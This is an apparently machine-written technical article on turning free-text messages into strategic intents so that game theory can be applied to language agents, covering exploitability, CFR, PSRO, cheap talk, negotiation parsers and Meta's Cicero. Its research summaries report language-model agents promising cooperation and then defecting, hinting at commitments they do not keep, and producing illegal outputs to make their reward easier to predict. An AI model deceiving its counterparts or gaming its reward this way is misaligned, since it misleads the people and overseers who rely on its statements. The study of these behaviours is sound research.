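# Turning free-text messages into strategic intents for game-theoretic analysis of language agents

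## Games, messages and exploitability

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each decision-maker's result depends on what the others do. Its methods for computing good play start from a list of the moves open to each player. A language agent, meaning a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal in conversation, has no such list because it can bargain, bluff or argue using any sentence. Researchers who want to apply game theory to these agents therefore sort messages into a small set of intents, or strategic moves, such as a threat or an offer at a certain price. They then analyse an abstract game, in which players choose intents, in place of the original free-text game, in which players can send any text. The main difficulty with this approach is determining how far results from the abstract game apply to the free-text game. An agent that does well against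 every opponent in the abstract game may still lose in the free-text game to an opponent whose wording is effective against it.

### A coin, a message and a guess

Matching pennies with a message has two players, a Hider and a Guesser. The Hider puts a coin on the left or on the right and may then tell the Guesser where it is, truthfully or not. The Guesser, who cannot see the coin, names a side. If the guess is right, the Guesser takes 1 from the Hider; if it is wrong, the Hider takes 1 from the Guesser. These payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose for now that the Hider can only send "left", send "right" or stay silent. A round can then go in 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways.

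*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, defines an information set as a set of game states that the player to move cannot tell apart. When the Guesser hears "left", the coin may be on the left or the right, and the Guesser has to treat these two states alike. The Guesser has three information sets, one for each possible message. A strategy gives a probability for each available move in each information set, so the Guesser's strategy consists of three numbers: the probability of guessing left after "left", after "right" and after silence.

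A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. If the Hider always lies, the Guesser's best response is to guess the opposite of what it hears. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium of the coin game, the Hider places the coin evenly at random and sends messages unrelated to its location, while the Guesser ignores the messages and guesses evenly at random. Both then earn 0 on average, which is the value of the game, meaning the average amount each side can guarantee itself against any opponent.

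### Exploitability and NashConv

Few agents play an equilibrium exactly, and exploitability measures how much that costs them. Write $u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ for player $i$'s average payoff when it uses strategy $\sigma_i$ and its opponent uses $\sigma_{-i}$, and $v_i^*$ for the value of the game to player $i$. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_i) = v_i^* - \min_{\sigma_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

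A Hider who places the coin evenly but tells the truth 70% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4. A Guesser who believes every message wins 70% of rounds against this Hider and loses 30%, gaining 0.4 per round on average, and no other strategy does better. The believing Guesser has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in this game, because a Hider who always lies wins 1 from it in every round.

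NashConv describes a whole set of strategies $\sigma$ and not one agent. It is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, in the form that Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \left[ \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \right].$$

When the 70%-honest Hider plays the believing Guesser, the Guesser is already playing a best response and can gain nothing. The Hider loses 0.4 a round but could win 1, a gain of 1.4, so NashConv, the sum of the two gains, is 1.4. This equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, 0.4 and 1, as it always does in two-player zero-sum games, because the values of the game to the two players cancel. Usage varies, which can confuse comparisons between papers. Lanctot and colleagues call NashConv itself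 exploitability when there are two players, while Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide NashConv by the number of players, which would give 0.7 here. The single-agent figure is the relevant one for judging how safe a particular agent is.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent loses whatever the opponent wins, so the opponent who wins the most also does the most damage. An agent with exploitability 0.1 will, on average, do at most 0.1 worse than the value of the game against any opponent. A record of wins can't guarantee this. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with six cards, and it lost to a strong program by 0.72 per game. Its NashConv was 4.78, or 2.39 per seat, slightly worse than choosing moves at random (4.74), although the loss alone would suggest a mediocre player. But exploitability measures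 only the worst case, so, as Timbers and colleagues point out, a fine chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

Much of this no longer holds when the players' interests partly coincide. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both pairs of matching choices are equilibria with a NashConv of 0, although one gives each hunter 2 more than the other. An equilibrium strategy also doesn't protect the player who uses it. If Artemis plays her part of the better equilibrium and Calliope hunts rabbits, Artemis gets 0. Calliope gets 8, when hunting stag would have given her 9, so she isn't playing a best response.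 The choice that harms Artemis most is therefore different from the one that earns Calliope most. A low NashConv in a negotiation means only that neither side would gain much by changing its strategy alone.

### Two ways of computing an equilibrium

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, simulates two players playing a game repeatedly. For every move at every information set, the algorithm keeps a running average of regret, which is how much more that move would have earned than the strategy in use. It weights each regret by how likely the other player and chance were to lead to that information set. If a Guesser always guesses left on hearing "left", and a Hider always puts the coin on the right and lies, guessing right would have earned +1 instead of −1, so each round adds a regret of 2 for that move. After each round, the algorithm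 sets each move's probability in proportion to its positive regret, or makes all moves equally likely if none has positive regret. If both players' average regret falls below a small number ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

The method needs a stored number for every move at every information set. Even two-player limit Texas Hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, so Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar card sequences together until 5.73 × 10⁷ were left, then solved that smaller game. Within it, the best possible opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against their strategy, compared with 750 thousandths against a player who always folds. They warned that their strategy could still lose to one from outside the abstraction.

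Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues proposed, is an algorithm that gradually expands a short list of policies, or complete strategies, for each player. It plays every policy against every opposing policy and records the average payoffs in a table. It solves this table as a game to get a mixture of policies for each player. Then it trains a new policy for each player as a best response to the other's mixture, adds it to that player's list and repeats the process. In the coin game, suppose the lists start with a Hider who always hides left and a Guesser who always guesses left. The Hider's best response is to hide right. Once that policy is in the table, the Guesser's best response is to guess right. At the equilibrium of the resulting two-by-two table, each player chooses left and right with equal probability, and no new policy would improve either player's payoff.

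PSRO seldom finishes this quickly. In the worst case, double oracle, the older algorithm on which PSRO builds, has to add every strategy in the game before it stops, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees for the usual version of PSRO do not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Researchers are still working on the method for two-player zero-sum games, as in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

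CFR needs the full list of moves in advance, and PSRO needs a list that can grow. Free text is hostile to both. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 20-word messages is

$$10{,}000^{20} = (10^4)^{20} = 10^{80}.$$

One message from each side makes 10⁸⁰ × 10⁸⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰ combinations, about the number of decision points that Timbers and colleagues give for two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ were something a person might write, 10³⁰ would remain, and a Guesser who can receive any of them needs an information set for each. CFR cannot store a table that large. PSRO doesn't need the table, because one of its policies can be a language model able to write anything, but its best-response step then has the difficult task of finding the message that works. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language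 Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, applied both methods to dialogue by making the moves instructions to a language model, such as which tone to take. They required a finite set of instructions for CFR. PSRO could invent new ones, but they concede that it cannot cover all of language in a finite number of steps.

### Cheap talk

The economic theory of cheap talk gives some reason to hope that this enormous set can shrink without loss. Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs." The Hider's announcement is cheap talk because the payoffs depend only on where the coin is and what the Guesser says. Such messages can change payoffs only by changing what the listener does.

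The founding model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows a number, a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium the sender divides the possible numbers into intervals and, in effect, reveals only which interval contains the true one. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist; the theorem still holds.) Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a standard case that shows why the messages are so coarse. The number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to it, and the sender wants an action higher by 0.1. An exact report is not credible, since the sender would always add a little. Two messages can work, "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver answers with the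 midpoints of the two intervals, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either answer, so it is indifferent between the messages. The sender prefers "low" for smaller numbers and "high" for larger ones. No equilibrium with three intervals exists at this degree of conflict, and if the sender's bias reaches 0.25, the messages convey no information in any equilibrium.

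So a sender who can use any English sentence still ends up making one of two moves, and the words it uses for them are arbitrary. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who tells an employer whether her ability is high or low when she has no reason to lie. She could equally say "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer knows the code. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a white house, which is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw. The words differ, but only how speakers group the houses matters. In this standard model, wording matters only through what the listener infers from it. Wolitzky formally concludes that a model never needs more messages than the receiver has responses, including randomised ones, because any two messages that produce the same response can share a label. On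 this account, sorting messages into intents looks harmless.

Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Wolitzky notes that in zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as babbling. In the coin game, for example, a Guesser who ignores the messages and picks each option with equal probability guarantees an expected payoff of 0, and so does a Hider who places the coin with equal probability and sends no message. Since the payoffs sum to zero, both players must get an expected payoff of 0 in every equilibrium.

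But these are statements about equilibrium, and they describe a listener who responds only to inferences. Farrell and Rabin thought people behave somewhat differently. People start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to want it believed, and they seem to lie less, and doubt each other less, than is optimal in game theory. Language models may not fit the description either. A language model turns text into probabilities for what comes next, so it can respond differently to two messages that have the same strategic content but different wording. Training may bring the responses close together, but nothing guarantees that they match. Gemp and colleagues treat tone as a move in a bargaining game, citing earlier work that found it affects negotiations. A model playing the Guesser might guess evenly after "left", "right" and silence, but guess left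 more often after a long, apologetic paragraph about the coin. Its exploitability is zero if the Hider can choose only from the first three messages, but rises above zero if the Hider can also send the paragraph.

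## What an intent is and how text is turned into one

Before anyone can analyse a long, apologetic paragraph as a move in the coin game, something has to match it to a move on the list. The procedure that does this is the parser. Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $m$ for the newest message and $z$ for an intent from the list. The parser is a function

$$P(h, m) = z.$$

An agent that chooses intents also needs a way back to language. The generator takes the conversation and a chosen intent and writes a message. Many wordings can serve one intent, so the generator is usually a probability distribution over messages:

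$$m \sim G(\cdot \mid h, z).$$

Both maps must take the conversation so far into account, because the same words can count as different moves at different times. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bargaining program built on this pattern. Under its rules, "How about 225?" is a proposal if nobody has named a price yet, a counter-offer if it changes the price under discussion, and a sign of insistence if it repeats the previous offer.

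The two maps look like a code and its decoder, but they need not be inverses. Start from an intent, generate a message and parse it. The probability of getting the original intent back is

$$r(h, z) = \Pr_{m \sim G(\cdot \mid h, z)}\left[P(h, m) = z\right],$$

and a well-built system can bring this close to 1. Going from a message to its intent and back to a message works much less well. Suppose the parser assigns "left" both to the single word and to an apologetic paragraph that ends by naming the left side, while the generator always writes the single word. Then $r = 1$ for "left", but the paragraph comes back as one word. A better generator couldn't recover the apology, because the intent holds no record of it. Something is lost in this way whenever two messages share an intent, and the method only makes the game smaller because messages share intents. A high value of $r$ also covers only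 the messages that the generator writes, and an opponent writes its own.

### Bargaining with coarse dialogue acts

Neural negotiation programs before 2018 learned strategy and wording together. Training them to get better deals through reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward) often made their language ungrammatical or repetitive. He et al. therefore split the work among three modules. A parser turns each message into a "coarse dialogue act", which is an intent plus any arguments, such as propose(150). A manager chooses the next act based on the past acts and the description of the situation, without seeing the words. A generator then writes the message, with access to the whole conversation.

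He et al. tried the design on two tasks. In the main task, a buyer and a seller bargain over an item from a real ad on the classifieds site Craigslist. Both see the listing price, and the buyer also has a private target price. They collected 6,682 of these conversations between paid workers. In the other task, Deal or No Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls that are worth different amounts to each agent.

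One of the Craigslist conversations concerns a ten-year-old television listed at 275 dollars, for which the buyer hopes to pay 192. The buyer says that 275 is a little high and asks about 150, which becomes propose(150). The seller answers that 150 is too low, asks for 245 and offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. All of that becomes counter(245). The parser relies on keywords, a price detector and a few if-then rules:

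| Intent | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| greet | "hi", "hello", "hey" and similar words |
| disagree | "no", "not", "n't", "nothing" |
| agree | no disagreement, and "ok", "great", "deal", "that works" or similar |
| insist | the same offer as the previous one |
| inquire | an opening question word, or an opening "do" or "are" |
| intro | a greeting, "how are you" or "interested" |
| propose | the first mention of a price |
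| vague-price | no price, but "come down", "lowest", "too high" or similar |
| counter | a new price |
| inform | the previous act was inquire |

The parser checks its rules in a fixed order and keeps the first match. If nothing matches, it outputs "unknown". The order matters because a message can match more than one rule. For example, when the seller of the television answers a question about scratches, the answer contains "aren't", so both the disagree and inform rules match it.

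The manager is a small neural network that predicts the next act. It learns either by imitating people or by reinforcement learning. It receives prices on a scale where 1 is the agent's target and 0 is its bottom line. The seller of the television has a target of 275 and a bottom line of 70% of that, so a price of 245 becomes 0.64. The generator looks up sentences that people used for the same intent after the same kind of act, picks one that suits the conversation, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the number.

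A deal takes effect only when one side enters a formal offer and the other accepts it, so the chat is cheap talk. The formal offers are already structured and need no parser. Each side's utility is 1 at its own target (the listing price, for the seller) and 0 halfway between the two targets. If the television sells for 225, the buyer gets 0.20 and the seller −0.20. He et al. call this a zero-sum game, but the payoffs add up to zero only when there is a deal, because their training reward gives −1 for failing to agree.

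They put nine versions of the program online. Workers chatted with a program or with each other, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The Craigslist results include these:

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Utility | Agreement rate | Length in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Words, imitation | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 7.8 |
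| Acts, imitation | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Acts, with hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Words, reinforcement learning for utility | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Acts, reinforcement learning for utility | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 |

Among the models that only imitated people, acts had a modest advantage over words. He and colleagues found no significant difference in human-likeness, and on Deal or No Deal the word-based model had the higher average, 3.8 against 3.2. They also contradict themselves about which model came closer to human statistics, naming the word-based model in the text and the act-based model in a table caption. On Craigslist the act-based model was closer on utility and agreement, and the word-based model was closer on length.

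The designs differed more clearly after reinforcement learning. When the word-based model was trained for utility, three sentences made up 81.6% of its output. When it was trained for fairness or for long conversations, three sentences made up all of it. The act-based models stayed coherent because training changed which acts they chose but not the human sentences available to the generator.

But the act-based model trained for utility reached a deal in only 22% of conversations, and its utility of 1.00 evidently counts only those deals. If each failure counts as −1, as in training, its average is 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56, compared with about −0.08 for the version with hand-written price rules. The utility-trained model had learned to name a price and refuse to move. This worked on its training partner, a fixed model that usually gave in after a few turns, but it annoyed people. A strategy over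 intents can therefore do very well against a simulated opponent and badly against a real one, even when the messages are fluent.

### Four meanings of "intent"

Most intents in He and colleagues' work are speech acts, meaning what a message does in the conversation, such as offering, threatening or asking. *BEDA* (2025) traces the idea to speech act theory, which treats these acts as the functional units of communication. A message's function can differ from its grammatical form. For example, "Can you lower the price some?" is grammatically a question, but a seller will take it as a request. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) therefore labels an utterance's syntactic form and its function on separate layers.

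Other researchers use "intent" to mean the move that the speaker plans to make, as in Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. A speaker may also want the listener to expect a particular move, which is the same as the planned move only if the speaker is honest. Some researchers also include the manner of speaking, as Gemp and colleagues did when they made tone a move in a bargaining game.

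*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) defines intent by the effect a message is meant to have on the listener. Its agent plays social deduction games, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is who. Before speaking, the agent lists three desired and three undesired replies from the next player. The actual reply depends on the listener as much as on the message.

These meanings differ in who can observe the intent. Anyone who reads the conversation can judge a speech act or a tone, but only the speaker can observe its own plan and what it wants others to believe. A system has access to its own agent's plan, because it chose the plan before generating the message, but it has to estimate an opponent's.

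An abstract game misrepresents the real one if the listener sees labels that depend on hidden information. If an analyst labels each announcement in the coin game "truth" or "lie" and lets the Guesser see the label, the Guesser wins every round in which the Hider speaks, because it knows whether to believe the announcement. The real Guesser doesn't see these labels, so the abstract game can include hidden plans as the speaker's private choices but not as labels on its messages.

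### Hard cases

The speech act, the plan and the wished-for belief usually match in plain, honest talk but diverge in a lie. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested language models on 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns a player more in a single round, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their example of a diagnostic report, an agent writes in round 9 that it will keep cooperating to the end, then defects in round 10. The speech act is a promise and the tone is friendly. The agent wants the other player to expect cooperation, and it may already be planning to defect. The defection doesn't prove that it was, because the agent could have changed its mind between rounds. The agent also wrote a short explanation of each decision, and near the end it noted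 that nobody can retaliate after the last round. But Xie and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

Hints are harder to classify because the speaker leaves the important part unsaid. In another run of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the model Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds. Its messages were warm throughout but never clearly committed it to a move in the final round, when it defected. Between rounds 1–3 and rounds 4–9, its score for cooperative tone slipped from 91 to 86 out of 100, while its score for strength of commitment fell from 79 to 55. Its tone suggested cooperation without promising it, so a parser that labels only speech acts has to overstate this as a promise or understate it as reassurance or small talk. He and colleagues' vague-price label, a rare example of an intent for hints, covers messages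 like "that's too high" that press for a better price without naming one.

A conditional promise doesn't fit a list of single moves either. The seller of the television would deliver free to a nearby buyer, but counter(245) leaves out both the delivery and the condition. Xie and colleagues' label for conditional offers covers offers that depend on what the other player does, so a condition about distance fits it only loosely. The label also has no arguments, so it records that a message contains an "if" but not what follows it. As a planned move, a conditional promise is a small strategy, with one move for each way the condition could turn out. Game theory can represent such strategies easily, but the list of intents has to include them.

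The seller also makes more than one move in the same message, rejecting 150, asking for 245 and offering a service. A parser that gives each message one label has to leave out some of these moves. Elsewhere in that conversation, the seller says hello and confirms that the television is still available, but the message is labeled only as greet. Allowing more labels per message makes the game larger. With 15 labels, allowing one or two per message gives 15 + (15 × 14)/2 = 120 possibilities for each message. An exchange of two messages then has 14,400 possibilities, compared with 225 when each message gets one label.

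Finally, people mention prices that they aren't offering. If a buyer's first mention of a price is "$275 is too high", a parser that follows the published rules literally will record that the buyer proposed 275. The vague-price rule doesn't help, since it applies only to messages that contain no price. Similarly, one worker selling a fitness tracker said "I am not going lower than $50", which states a limit and is not quite an offer of 50.

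Such a mistake can spread to the generator, which searches sentences by the labels the parser gave them. If asked to propose 200, it could retrieve "[price] is too high" and write "$200 is too high". The parser would label this propose(200), so the round trip from intent to message and back would look perfect, even though a human seller would read the message as a complaint. $r$ measures whether the generator and the parser agree, so it cannot detect an error they share.

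### Fifteen labels and a model as judge

Language models can now label messages without keyword rules. Xie and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to assign every message in their games exactly one of 15 labels: proposing cooperation, promising, making a conditional offer, appealing to norms, threatening, reassuring, conceding, sharing information, withholding information, deceiving or misdirecting, accusing, defending oneself, making a demand or ultimatum, small talk, and neutral talk about the rules. They use the labels to describe how models communicate, such as by counting promises and threats, but don't solve a game over them.

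The list mixes several meanings of intent. Threatening is a speech act, reassurance and small talk are partly matters of manner, and deception depends on what the speaker knows and wants others to believe. A false promise fits two labels, though the judge may give only one. The judge's input also includes the move that the speaker chose in the same round, which the listener doesn't see. That is reasonable for evaluating a model after the game. In an abstract game, though, showing the listener the deception label would repeat the mistake of the "truth" and "lie" labels in the coin game.

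The evidence that the labels are reliable is encouraging but incomplete. Two people independently labelled a sample and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't test the judge. To test the judge, Xie and colleagues compared its scores with those of three expert raters on 200 episodes. They report "strong agreement" without giving a coefficient, and say that the disagreements were mostly about borderline categories. They also ran the judge five times on each message and took the majority label. Since they set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output vary as little as possible, the vote mostly guards against random slips and would not correct a misreading that the judge makes every time.

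Other researchers have found this kind of labelling harder. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, four people labelled 176 utterances from a cooperative game and agreed poorly with one another, and a model's agreement was lower still. That scheme has five layers of labels and covers spoken dialogue, so its results don't transfer directly to a list of 15 labels for written messages, but they suggest that reliability has to be checked for each list of intents and each game.

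### Mapping output to legal moves

If the game itself has only a few legal moves, the parser can be exact. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied whether one language model can steer what another learns while the two play each other repeatedly. They trained pairs of agents based on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on games with two moves per player. Each agent produces one token, a word or piece of a word, per round. The vocabulary is far larger than the list of moves, so they wrote an explicit map from tokens $w$ to moves. In the prisoner's dilemma it is

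$$\phi(w) = \begin{cases} \text{cooperate} & \text{if } w = \text{"C"}, \\ \text{defect} & \text{if } w = \text{"D"}, \\ \text{null} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They could have blocked every token except "C" and "D", but they worried that this would distort the model's probabilities or slow down training. They could also have divided the whole vocabulary between the two moves, but the model would then have had to learn arbitrary facts unrelated to strategy, such as which move "banana" stands for.

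An illegal token counts as the null move, whose payoff is one unit below the lowest legal payoff in the game. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 4, the null payoff is −1. In matching pennies it is −2. If only the opponent's output is illegal, the program discards the round for the player who made a legal move. Since null always gives a lower payoff than either legal move, a player trying only to maximize its payoff never chooses it.

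Under the default settings, some agents learned during training to produce many illegal tokens despite the penalty. Part of training teaches the model to predict its own future reward, and errors in that prediction sometimes outweighed the reward itself. Some agents produced illegal tokens because this made the reward easier to predict. Garcia Segura and colleagues lowered the weight on prediction and made other adjustments. In their main results, illegal moves made up between 0.1% and 2% of actions.

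Mapping text to intents exactly didn't protect the agents from exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent trained to steer its opponent averaged 3.96 per round and the opponent 0.10, while two ordinary learners got 1 each. In matching pennies, the trained agent won 0.99 per round, although the value of the game is 0. The opponent lost because of what it had learned to do, not because messages were misread. Garcia Segura and colleagues count the fixed tokens as a limitation, since agents that could talk might also signal their plans or negotiate.

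*MINDGAMES* (2026), a platform on which language models play social and strategic games, applies the same idea to longer output. It defines an agent's possible actions as all the text a model can generate, then specifies the subset admissible for a given player in a given state. Each game has its own rules for handling inadmissible text.

Garcia Segura and colleagues note that their map could itself be a language model, which would allow open-ended text. Like Xie and colleagues' judge, it would then be a parser that could misread messages. The penalty would also be harder to apply to open-ended text. A player who answers "banana" in the prisoner's dilemma has broken the rules and can be penalized, but a buyer who responds to a price with a story about a sick relative has not, even if the parser outputs "unknown", and the seller still has to reply.

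## Cicero: intents as planned moves

Players of the board game Diplomacy can talk about anything, but every conversation leads up to a choice among legal moves on a board. In 2022, a team at the technology company Meta used those moves as intents. Their program, Cicero, negotiated with people in ordinary English and finished well above the average player in an online league. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes the design. Most of the technical detail is in a long companion document by the same team, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

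### The game

Seven players, each controlling a European power such as France or Turkey, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, players give one order to each of their armies and fleets. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across the sea. All orders take effect at the same time. If two units contest the same region, the one with more support usually gets it, and if their support is equal, both usually stay where they were. Players can support each other's units and seldom get far without doing so.

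Before submitting orders, the players talk privately in pairs. No promise is binding, so the messages are cheap talk in Farrell and Rabin's sense. But talk is more useful here than in the coin game, because two players who coordinate can both gain at a third player's expense.

Most games end without an outright winner. In the version Cicero played, the game stops after the fictional year 1908, and each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of the number of centres it holds. If one player holds 10 centres and the other six hold 4 each, the leader gets 100/(100 + 6 × 16), or 51%. The average score is always one seventh, about 14.3%.

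### What counts as an intent

Cicero's intents are sets of orders for two players, the sender and the recipient of a message. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the orders that the two are most likely to give, this turn and for a short time afterwards, if neither says anything more. In the notation used above for a parser,

$$P(h, m) = \arg\max_z \Pr(z \mid h, m, \text{no further messages}).$$

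In one example, England asks France whether it would like the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. The intent is that the army stays in Belgium with English support. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England writes "Alright I'll support you in". The intent of this reply is that the army moves to Holland with English support, although England names neither Belgium nor Holland.

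This definition combines the speaker's plan with the effect on the listener, and it ignores the speech act. A polite request and a threat have the same intent if they make the same orders most likely. Every message, even "thanks", has an intent, because some set of orders is always the most likely.

### Labelling 13 million messages

The website webDiplomacy supplied 40,408 games with conversations, containing 12.9 million messages. None of the messages had an intent label, and there were too many to label by hand. The orders that the two players later submitted can be misleading as labels. If a player promises support and then attacks, the friendly message is labeled with the attack. An honest player may also change plans after a later message. A generator trained on many such labels would learn to rely less on the intent, and the planner would lose control over what the generator writes.

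Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as labels. To keep lies out of the training data, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When labelling a message, they cut off the conversation immediately after it so that later changes of plan couldn't affect the label. They then added an invented exchange in which each player tells the other, "I've entered those orders." This made an unanswered proposal look accepted, so the model predicted the proposed orders.

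They tested the labels on 194 messages that they had matched to orders by hand. A prediction counted as correct if it contained those orders. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above:

| Labelling model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations | 87% |
| With the invented agreement | 93% |
| Trained only on "truthful" turns | 97% |

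The better starting model produced the largest gain, 10 points, and removing suspected lies added 4. The final model made about six errors on 194 messages. This is a good result, but the test messages were an easy kind because they point to particular orders, as in "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" The test doesn't show how well the model interprets hints or apologies. It also doesn't score any orders the model predicted beyond those in the hand-made label.

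A model trained this way labels messages at face value, so if a player falsely promises support, the label is the promised support. This avoids the "truth" and "lie" labels that would reveal the Hider's secret in the coin game. The sender's half of a label can still depend on private information, because the labelling model's input includes the sender's conversations with all players. This is harmless in Cicero because it uses the labels only to train other models and never shows them to an opponent.

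### From intents to messages

The generator is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards. It was trained to reproduce each human message given the conversations so far, the board, recent orders, the sender's rating and the intent label. During play, the planner supplies the intent, and the rating is always set to the highest level so that the generator imitates strong players. Because the intents contain only legal orders, the generator doesn't have to work out which moves are possible.

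To find out how much this helped, two expert players judged messages written for 126 situations. They were members of the team but didn't know which model had written each message.

| Generator | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Plus the board and recent orders | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Plus intents (Cicero) | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

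Intents had the clearest effect on consistency with the plan. Cicero's generator failed to match its plan in 9 of the 126 messages, compared with 30 for the plain language model. A vague friendly message fits almost any plan, which may explain how the plain model was consistent in 76.19% of messages without knowing the plan. The experts picked the situations for being interesting, so the percentages may differ in ordinary play.

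### Choosing an intent during play

An intent specifies orders for both players. For its own orders, Cicero uses the ones it currently plans to give. This makes its messages mostly honest and helps it coordinate, but it risks revealing to an enemy where Cicero will attack.

For the recipient's half, Cicero shortlists plausible sets of orders and picks the one that is best for Cicero. A set makes the shortlist if it is at least one tenth as likely as the most likely set under each of two models. One model predicts what the recipient will do, and the other predicts what a person would propose at this point in the conversation. Suppose both models give Turkey a 50% chance of holding its position, a 20% chance of supporting Cicero's attack and a 3% chance of abandoning a supply centre. Cicero would gain most if Turkey abandoned the centre, but 3% is below the 5% cut-off. If support is better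 for Cicero than holding, Cicero will ask for support.

A model that imitates people fills in both players' orders for later turns. Cicero repeats the calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. So Cicero can make a promise that matches its current plan and still break it a minute later, without ever deliberately lying.

### Planning with piKL

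To choose its orders, Cicero needs to predict what the other six players will do. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) explains that a model that only imitates people is easy to fool. People usually write that they are glad about an agreement only when they have made one, so the model may act as though it had agreed whenever it receives such a message. In the supplement, Brown and colleagues show a position where the imitation model gives a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia, which would prefer Belgium, then writes "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" The model now gives Belgium an 85% probability, although nobody had agreed to that move.

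Cicero corrects these predictions with an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player $i$ wants a high score but also stays close to the human-like policy $\tau_i$ that the imitation model predicts, called the anchor policy. The player maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

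$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor. It is 0 when the two are identical and becomes large when a player often makes moves that the anchor policy almost never makes. The number λ sets how much this matters. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a) \exp\left(\frac{u_i(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

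Take the position after Russia's false message. Suppose the anchor gives 85% to Belgium and the other 15% to Norway, and that Norway is worth 0.05 more to England, on a scale where the whole score is 1. The prediction then depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Predicted probability of Norway |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.03 | 48% |
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% |

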